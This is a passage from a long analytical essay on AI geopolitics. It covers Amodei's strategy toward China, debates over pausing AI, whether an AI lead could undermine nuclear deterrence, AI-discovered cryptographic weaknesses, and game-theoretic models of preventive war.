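Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei wants for the United States. One would place autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior human overseers, so that the weapons would not carry out every order they were given. Another would ban governments from using fully autonomous weapons at home. A one-party state might qualify without holding elections, because most of the conditions concern AI. But it would need institutions with the power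 to stop its leaders, and the Chinese Communist Party does not allow courts or legislatures to overrule it.

The party would also have to dismantle much of what it has built. Anthropic describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. The party's leaders may well think they need such tools to stay in power.

If China stayed outside the entente, its government would have no promise of being left alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says democracies should be able to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI for repression, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. He raises, without fully committing to it, the stronger position that people can't accept autocracy as a form of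 government at all once powerful AI exists.

*Machines of Loving Grace* has a similar aim but a gentler tone. Amodei hopes that democracies will provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He thinks democracies probably won't need to spread propaganda, only to counter attacks and let information flow freely. A government that depends on censorship would still see this as an attempt to overthrow it.

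Anthropic, as a company, uses milder wording. It hopes for peaceful relations between China and the world, and it wants democracies to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, which assumes those states will still exist to negotiate. Amodei says he isn't singling China out from animus, and that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

But China's leaders, not its people, would decide whether to accept the coalition's terms and whether to use nuclear weapons. The leaders would also benefit from new medicines and faster growth, but they would lose power and perhaps face prosecution. Their government might therefore take risks to avoid an offer that would be very good for China. Depending on which passage they believed, Chinese leaders might expect to bargain with the coalition, live under containment, or become the target of a campaign to remove them, and a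 cautious government would prepare for the last of these.

### Why not negotiate a halt instead?

No country would be cornered if all sides stopped building powerful AI before anyone had won, but Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they wouldn't stop. The recipe is so simple, he says, that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so almost as quickly. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, autocracies would carry on for the enormous economic and military rewards. Amodei can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop without "any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

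Amodei prefers to slow autocracies down by denying them chips, which doesn't require their agreement. That gives democracies a buffer of a few years, part of which they can use to build AI more carefully. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested using six months of a two-year lead this way, the same split as Aschenbrenner. He added that if the United States and China were level, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate everyone else.

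By September 2026, Amodei was more worried about the speed of progress and more willing to talk to autocracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes slowing down without stopping. Its third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies. In the United States, Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which he calls the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An agreement with China would need something comparable in Chinese laboratories.

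Until such an agreement exists, Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than the American lead. If they slowed by more, he argues in a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, projects associated with the Communist Party would pull ahead. The party would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)", according to a quotation in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He suggests that China could think its time to act was running out.

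The rule currently leaves little room to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". If the lead is six months, American companies can't slow down by a year on their own without losing it. If both countries agreed to slow down equally, America would keep its lead.

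China might refuse for the same reason. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

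Lifland's plan tests Amodei's assumption that autocracies would never stop. But if the American lead is only a few months, pausing that long for the test could use it up before negotiators had agreed on anything. Lifland thinks the risk is worth taking because he expects safety to require many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the United States could win.

In November, Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei backs three bills against China's access to chips and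 thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Shultz reports that Amodei, in an interview with CBS News, thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

So far, the Chinese response has concentrated on the export controls. The September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Two days later, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Public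 statements are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would accept in private, but it is hard to ask a rival to slow down with you while trying to make it fall further behind.

The enforcement problem also applies to the entente's bargain. A rival that agreed to "give up competing" could continue in secret, and the coalition would have to detect it. While China depended on foreign chips, the coalition could limit cheating by refusing to sell them. Once China made enough of its own, which Amodei expects within several years, the coalition would need inspections or threats, as a treaty would. The bargain's main advantage, as with Aschenbrenner's deal, would be the extra time to catch cheating.

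### How does this compare with *Situational Awareness*?

| | *Situational Awareness* | The entente strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | Preferably about two years, though a few months might be decisive | A "clear advantage" in 2024; 12 to 24 months by 2028 in Anthropic's paper |
| Timing of offer | Once it is clear that the United States will win | From the start for willing countries; the "worst adversaries" accept after they become isolated |
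| Terms | A noninterference guarantee and shared benefits, in return for limits on AI | Shared benefits for countries that support the coalition's aims or meet its standards; rivals stop competing |
| What is said of attack | Strong incentives for first strikes at first; probably a nuclear threat to protect data centres | Superiority deters aggression; a note warns that disagreement about deterrence could be destabilising |

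Aschenbrenner is more open about the danger, but he would make his offer late, leaving a cornered rival little time to consider it. Amodei would start earlier, giving a rival years to see how the coalition treated its members and whether it kept its promises. But he offers less to a government that doesn't want to change. Aschenbrenner would let the Communist Party keep governing China if it accepted limits on AI, while Amodei would admit China to the coalition only if the party gave up some of its methods of control.

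A coalition that combined Amodei's early offer with Aschenbrenner's guarantee would probably give Chinese leaders more reason to wait than either plan does alone. But it would have to tolerate repression inside China, possibly for as long as the party wanted, and ending that repression is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a lead.

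## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear rival?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat nuclear deterrents, and Amodei is not sure they would still work against it. Several specialists who have examined the problem weapon by weapon doubt that an AI lead could reliably disarm China or Russia. But a lead could make their arsenals less secure, and their leaders might not be able to tell by how much.

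Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote a 2025 article on AI and mutual assured destruction. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons at once, stop it from ordering a launch, or shoot down whatever it launches. A real attempt would probably combine them, because each alone would leave gaps.

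Missile silos are already vulnerable without advanced AI. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, the chance was about 90 percent, according to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos standing, and two would leave about two. Three per silo, or 600 in total, would still leave an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survived. A country that detects an attack can also launch its missiles before the warheads land, so the silos might be empty when they are hit.

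Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding, so AI could matter more there.

### Submarines

An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at sea, keep track of them all and destroy them at about the same time. Winter-Levy explained that this is hard because the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

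AI could help find submarines by combining signals too faint to use separately, such as sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and slight wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. But most of these drones have limited endurance, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters the rival defends. The rival could also jam the sensors or play submarine recordings through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

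Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. Winter-Levy agreed that the US Navy was good at this for a time, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but he thinks it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

China may have only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at a time, and Chinese and Russian submarines generally stay close to home. That leaves much less ocean to search, but the rival can also best protect its submarines there.

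*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a more worrying scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners expected that submarine to face at the end of its life.

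The paper assumes a tenfold speed-up to show how badly military planning would cope. As early evidence, it cites AI's promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical, but it reports no confirmed breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, someone would still have to build the detectors and deploy them at sea.

### Mobile launchers

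Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made such missiles harder to hide.

AI suits this problem well. The United States probably collects far more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI system on. Even if the system could only narrow down where a launcher might be, the attacker would need fewer nuclear warheads to destroy it.

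Many of the countermeasures are cheap and need no AI. A country can hang netting over roads, dig tunnels, make its trucks drive faster, and move them at night or under cloud. It can also build decoys. If it has 100 launchers and adds 400 decoys that the attacker's AI can't distinguish from them, the attacker must track and hit all 500 vehicles to be sure of destroying the 100 real launchers.

Critics of Lieber and Press made a similar point in a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society. They were not persuaded that seekers would gain the advantage, because Lieber and Press had not compared seekers' prospects with those of hiders. Predictions about AI need the same comparison.

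However, hiding only helps launchers that have left their bases. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, one of the most detailed public cases that AI could enable a disarming strike, points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. If an attack came without warning, almost all of the launchers would be at known locations, apart from a handful of submarines.

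Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise strike would have the best chance. But a dominance strategy would make surprise harder to achieve, because a rival that knew it had been losing for years would be more likely to have its launchers on the road.

### Command and warning systems

If an attacker could not destroy a rival's missiles, it might try to stop the rival from launching them. The American system for detecting attacks and sending launch orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Other nuclear powers also have backups. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where they could probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so using AI to locate them would give an attacker little help.

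Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would probably need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker could rehearse only on a model of the network built from incomplete intelligence.

The political scientist James Fearon also argues that disabling a command network works only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

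Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

This is the part of the sceptics' case most likely to be out of date. The interview appeared a month before Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, and AI has kept getting better at finding software flaws. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, though a country with weaker AI would do this more slowly. Physically isolating a network also helps, even if its software is poor.

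### Missile defence

Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the scheme, because even a good first strike would probably miss some weapons. A defence has to detect the launch, track missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads in less than 30 minutes.

Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at every incoming missile, it could engage at most 11 missiles. It would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11, assuming each shot was independent.

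According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space within a normal defence budget.

That estimate depends on AI transforming factories and rocket launches as well as design. It also has to allow for the rival's response, such as decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. AI would have to learn to recognise decoys from data that the rival controls, and the rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data.

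A rival could also avoid the missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Near-perfect missile defence might therefore leave the leader facing weapons that are harder to monitor, and attacks that are easier to mistake for terrorism.

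### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, close to China's present stockpile, and a first strike destroys 99 percent of them while defences stop 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of arriving. On average, 0.6 of a warhead arrives, and the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45 percent. For 1,700 warheads, slightly fewer than Russia has deployed on long-range forces, the chance is about 82 percent.

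The table shows how the danger changes as the attacker improves.

| Each warhead's chance of arriving | Average arriving, of 600 | Chance of at least one, of 600 | Chance of at least one, of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 45% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 6% | 16% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% |

To bring the risk that any of 600 warheads arrives below 1 percent, the attacker must reduce each one's chance of arriving to less than about 1 in 60,000. If the first strike still destroyed 99 percent, defences would have to stop all but about 1 in 600 of the surviving warheads, instead of all but 1 in 10.

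These figures are based on the assumption that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. Suppose the 600 were in 50 groups of 12, and each group had a 1 percent chance of surviving intact. The average number arriving would still be 0.6, but the chance of any arriving would fall from 45 to about 30 percent. When any did arrive, the average number would be about two instead of 1.3.

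Shared failures in the attacker's own systems could be much worse for it. Suppose an attacker calculates a 1 percent risk of at least one warhead arriving, but its defences have a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make them useless, such as an inability to recognise one type of decoy. If the flaw exists, about six warheads arrive. The overall risk of at least one arriving is therefore about 6 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the flaw, so more interceptors of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

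The calculation leaves out some things that would help the attacker. Some surviving missiles would fail, and China keeps most of its warheads apart from their launchers, so many of the 600 would be unusable in the first hours. A government willing to lose a city or two could also accept a risk much higher than 1 percent, and Pimpale suggests that authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may be more willing to accept such losses.

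### Could a leader move faster than its rival could adapt?

Pimpale and Fearon agree that a rival would respond. They differ over whether it could respond fast enough.

Pimpale argues that a country with better AI would defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. He estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability would take two to five years. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires AI that can do most programming and routine office work, but not superintelligence. He accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace, however capable the AI became.

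His timetable for AI itself already looks slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but in November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the best public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But a disarming strike would also need satellites and interceptors, and software can improve without any increase in their number.

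Fearon replies that a strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and that nobody could test them together. He cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable even for a very advanced machine. An AI's design for a better weapon would also have to pass through factories, budgets and military organisations.

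Fearon adds that some things would be unpredictable to any AI. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not predict the choice before the order went out. Fearon worries that if people ignore such limits, they will credit future AI with any power the laws of physics allow, and then no defence can seem adequate.

Fearon's case is stronger against a rival that is alert and spends heavily on protecting its weapons. Pimpale's is more plausible if the rival is slow, as the Soviet Union was when it took years to fix the weaknesses that let the US Navy follow its submarines. Lieber and Press expect the gap between the strongest nuclear powers and those with small arsenals to widen, though they think countries can still deploy nuclear weapons in ways that survive a first strike. On that view, China is more exposed than Russia, and North Korea is more exposed than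 either.

Lalwani said that a very sudden jump in AI could significantly change this judgement, because most of the countermeasures take time.

### The years before the capability is complete

A disarming strike would require so many satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors that they would be hard to hide. A rival would probably see them accumulating long before the leader could rely on them.

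If the leader improves from the first row of the table to the second, the average number of warheads arriving from an arsenal of 600 falls from six to less than one. The rival's generals might then tell their government that the deterrent is failing, but the leader would still face a 45 percent risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory. The rival would begin to feel cornered while its weapons could still do terrible harm. If Pimpale's estimate is right, this period could last for much of the two to five years.

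Pimpale considers building the capability in secret, which might prevent countermeasures. But the leader would have to carry out the strike to benefit, and a single spy could reveal the plan. Building it openly might persuade the rival to give in without a war, but would also give the rival time to respond. Aschenbrenner's deal requires building it openly, since China must know that it has lost before it accepts.

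The rival's fear could begin even earlier, before the leader had built anything. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it must strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Pruet and colleagues add that uncertainty alone about whether an opponent is about to gain an advantage can make preventive war attractive.

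Public claims about AI can add to this fear. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype, especially in the AI industry, about how AI will transform deterrence. A Chinese planner can't safely assume the claims are hype, because the American companies making them have unreleased models and some work with the US military.

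A frightened government could make war more likely without attacking, by cutting the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) highlights this danger from Winter-Levy and Lalwani's work. Fewer steps would make it harder for an enemy to block retaliation but leave less time to recognise a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress, like the progress itself, can affect how much risk states take in adding AI to their nuclear systems.

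The leader could also overestimate its ability to disarm a rival. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 suggested that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Nobody could test this estimate without starting a nuclear war. An AI system's forecast would have the same problem, and could seem more convincing because few people would understand how the system had reached it.

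Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Fearon also considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. But an overconfident president could help cause such a crisis by pressing the rival too hard, even without planning a strike.

### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

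A recent discovery made with AI shows how a rival's uncertainty could grow even when satellites can see nothing. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

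The public first learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited private disclosures from AI companies. The agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to newer forms of encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The public statements do not mention any private warning to China or Russia.

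None of this shows that AI can interfere with nuclear weapons. The companies did not name the algorithms, and nobody has said publicly that nuclear command systems use them, though that silence does not prove the systems are safe. Breaking a code would not give an attacker access to an isolated network, let alone stop a launch or locate a submarine. Fearon suggests that nuclear forces could also protect important messages with random codes printed on paper and held by both sender and receiver, which would not rely on the same mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards do not share the weaknesses.

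Ten months earlier, Pruet and colleagues had listed AI breakthroughs in codebreaking as a possible threat to nuclear stability. They feared that compromised communications could lead to fake messages, misunderstandings and escalation. The December discoveries make the first step, compromised communications, more plausible. The companies found weaknesses that had always existed, and they needed no new factory, satellite or weapons test, so a rival watching for a visible military build-up would have missed the discoveries.

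A Chinese official would want to know how long the US government had known about the weaknesses and whether it had used them. The companies' statement doesn't answer either question, and the official might not believe an American denial.

Suspicion is already high. In November, a Chinese cybersecurity executive told the Global Times that Western countries had "spared no effort" in turning AI into a weapon (Guo and Li, 2026, *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*). The article also cited a report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

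The companies had good reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing them would have helped attackers everywhere. The warning should also help China, which can replace its own vulnerable encryption. Still, the US government knew first and had a say in what everyone else learned. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calling cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Chinese leaders would have to consider whether the companies would announce a discovery that threatened only China's weapons.

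## Why might a losing rival refuse the offer?

A rival that knows it has lost the AI race may refuse even generous terms, because it would have to accept them just as the other side was becoming strong enough to break them. If it doubts that the terms will last, it may prefer to fight while it still can, even though both sides would be better off with a deal that held.

### How a deal that suits both sides can fail

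War is destructive, so two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 30 to each on average, while splitting the territory evenly is worth 50. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments sometimes fight anyway.

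One of his answers is the commitment problem. No court or police force can enforce agreements between states. A rising power can promise to be generous in ten years, but by then it will be able to demand more, and its weaker rival will have to give way. If the rival foresees this, it may attack before its position gets worse.

This can happen even if nobody is malicious or mistaken. In Fearon's model, both governments know each other's strength and motives, and both want to avoid a war. Even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger. Chinese leaders could believe that the United States would never invade and still fear the terms it might set for Taiwan, trade or Chinese politics.

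The declining state fights when:

Value of fighting now > the most the leader can hand over today + what the rival can enforce later

The right-hand side is the value of letting the race run its course, which is X in the earlier sketch of a cornered rival. The last term of X covers only what the rival could secure through its own strength. A promise adds nothing to it unless the rival has some reason to think the leader will keep its word.

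Fearon's condition for the declining state to attack now is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, and c is the harm war does to the declining state. The value of δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much governments care about the next period compared with this one. The case for attacking now is stronger when the rising state's chances improve more and when war does the declining state less harm.

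Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same logic covers several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups. He argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If it takes 30 years, the leader can compensate its rival a little at a time, and no single step is worth a war. Aschenbrenner expects most of the shift to happen within a few years.

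### A worked case

Suppose everything the leader and its rival might fight over is worth 100, with 10 of that value in the present and 90 in the future. The rival has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 5 percent chance once the leader has turned its AI into weapons. War would do 15 worth of damage to the rival.

Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to the rival. If the rival keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole of the present, worth 10. The rival could not enforce a promise of more later, because war would then be worth 0.05 × 90 − 15 = −10.5, and it would do better to give in. Peace is therefore worth at most 10, so the rival fights now.

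The table shows how the answer changes with the cost of war and with what the rival believes about its future.

| Situation | Fighting now | Peace, at most | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 15, and the rival believes no promises | 40 − 15 = 25 | 10 | Fight |
| War is nuclear and costs 60 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 10 | Wait |
| War costs 60, but the rival expects the leader to destroy its regime later, a loss of 50 | −20 | 10 − 50 = −40 | Fight |
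| War costs 15, and the rival believes a guarantee worth 20 later | 25 | 10 + 20 = 30 | Accept |

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a losing rival will usually wait rather than attack, even if it expects to lose almost everything it was competing for. Nuclear weapons no longer deter the rival when it expects something worse than losing the competition. In the third row, the rival expects war to leave it worse off than it is today, but it fights because it expects peace to be even worse.

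A rival may refuse even if it isn't certain that the leader would destroy its regime. If it thinks the chance of that is r, peace is worth 10 − 50r, which drops below the −20 value of war once r passes 60 percent. A leader that could lower the rival's estimate from 70 to 50 percent would prevent the war without any change in either side's weapons.

A guarantee doesn't have to be certain to work, either. In the first row, the rival needs only another 15 from the future to prefer peace. If the leader promised it half the future, worth 45, the rival would accept if it saw at least a one-in-three chance of receiving it.

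The third row depends on what the cost of 60 includes. A regime that started a nuclear war and lost would probably fall. If the 60 leaves that out, the rival faces a 60 percent chance of losing another 50, which lowers the value of fighting to −50. That is worse than the −40 from waiting, so the rival waits. Desperation makes war attractive only if the regime is more likely to survive war than peace. A cornered government may therefore prefer sabotage or a limited threat to an all-out attack.

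### What the model leaves out

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. But a deal that is good for a country can be bad for its rulers, as with Amodei's offer to China. A leader who wanted to accept might also fear that hardliners would call the deal surrender and stage a coup. The offer would then have to reassure the army and the security services as well as the leader.

The model also assumes that both sides know the odds. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance summary of research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, discusses the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he didn't. A state can therefore suffer a preventive attack even if it isn't growing stronger. Mistakes about AI could be easier to make. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*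 points out that satellites can reveal a data centre's size, but not which algorithms it is running.

The model doesn't include accidents. A government that had decided to wait could still launch its missiles because of a false alarm.

The model also leaves out the option of refusing the offer and relying on nuclear weapons, as North Korea does. In a later chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. He notes that the United States' enormous advantage has given it no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

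Partly for these reasons, the model is a poor guide to how likely war is. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and concluded that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a country with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI would be to attack to prevent one. If they are right, the rival would also need a guarantee that the leader would not bomb its data centres.

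### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

Two governments gave up nuclear weapons or a programme to build them in return for better relations with stronger states. Any Chinese or North Korean official who read the AI offer would know both cases.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it.

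The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons but did not fight for it.

Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a nuclear weapon design on the black market, but it never had a bomb. In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American and British teams flew out the most sensitive equipment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

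In 2011, Gaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising, and the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's 2003 weapons deal as a trick to disarm the country before attacking it.

Western governments probably made their 2003 bargain with Gaddafi in good faith. They had not formally promised to stay out of a Libyan civil war, and nobody knew then that there would be one. But this would hardly reassure a dictator, because those governments' successors bombed Gaddafi anyway, for reasons that many of their own citizens considered good.

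A noninterference guarantee to China would face a similar test if, ten years later, the Communist Party used AI-controlled police against mass protests. An American president with a decisive advantage could stop the crackdown, and many voters would want the president to do so. Amodei already wants to treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

The cases are limited as evidence about China, which has a working arsenal. Ukraine couldn't easily have used the warheads on its soil, and Libya was years from having any. Failed guarantees also attract more attention than successful ones. The Soviet Union, for example, withdrew its troops from Austria in 1955 in return for Austrian neutrality and never sent them back. Still, Ukraine and Libya both gave up something they could not quickly rebuild in exchange for promises that the other side could break in a day.

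### Why good intentions are hard to prove

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". It identifies two difficulties that a decisive advantage would make worse.

The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it later. Losing 100 billion dollars would hurt now, but it might not matter if the US economy had grown tenfold. The "type shift problem" is that the country's aims may change. A new president could take office, or the same president could develop new ambitions that overwhelming power had made possible. Libya is an example of a type shift, since different leaders faced a different situation eight years later.

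Because of these problems, most of the usual ways of showing good faith would not work. A country can show that it is serious by spending money, but an aggressive United States would spend it too, because it would gain even more than a sincere one from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready. Breaking a public promise could damage its reputation, but it would need other countries' trust less once it dominated them. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that AI might become good enough at detecting lies to show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties. That could help rivals judge the current leaders, but it would reveal little about their successors.

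Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme situations. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one for conquest. It may also expect to catch up, in which case the guarantee would only have to last until then. In these situations, some reassurance might be enough to keep the rival from attacking, as the worked case suggests. The United States would therefore do best to use several weak measures together.

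### Making the offer early

An offer made before either side is winning can be more generous, because neither knows which will need it. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner will get 10,000 units and the loser will be left with 1, but they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

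The example assumes that both governments care about proportional gains in resources, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers 50 times that. An even split remains better for both sides as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

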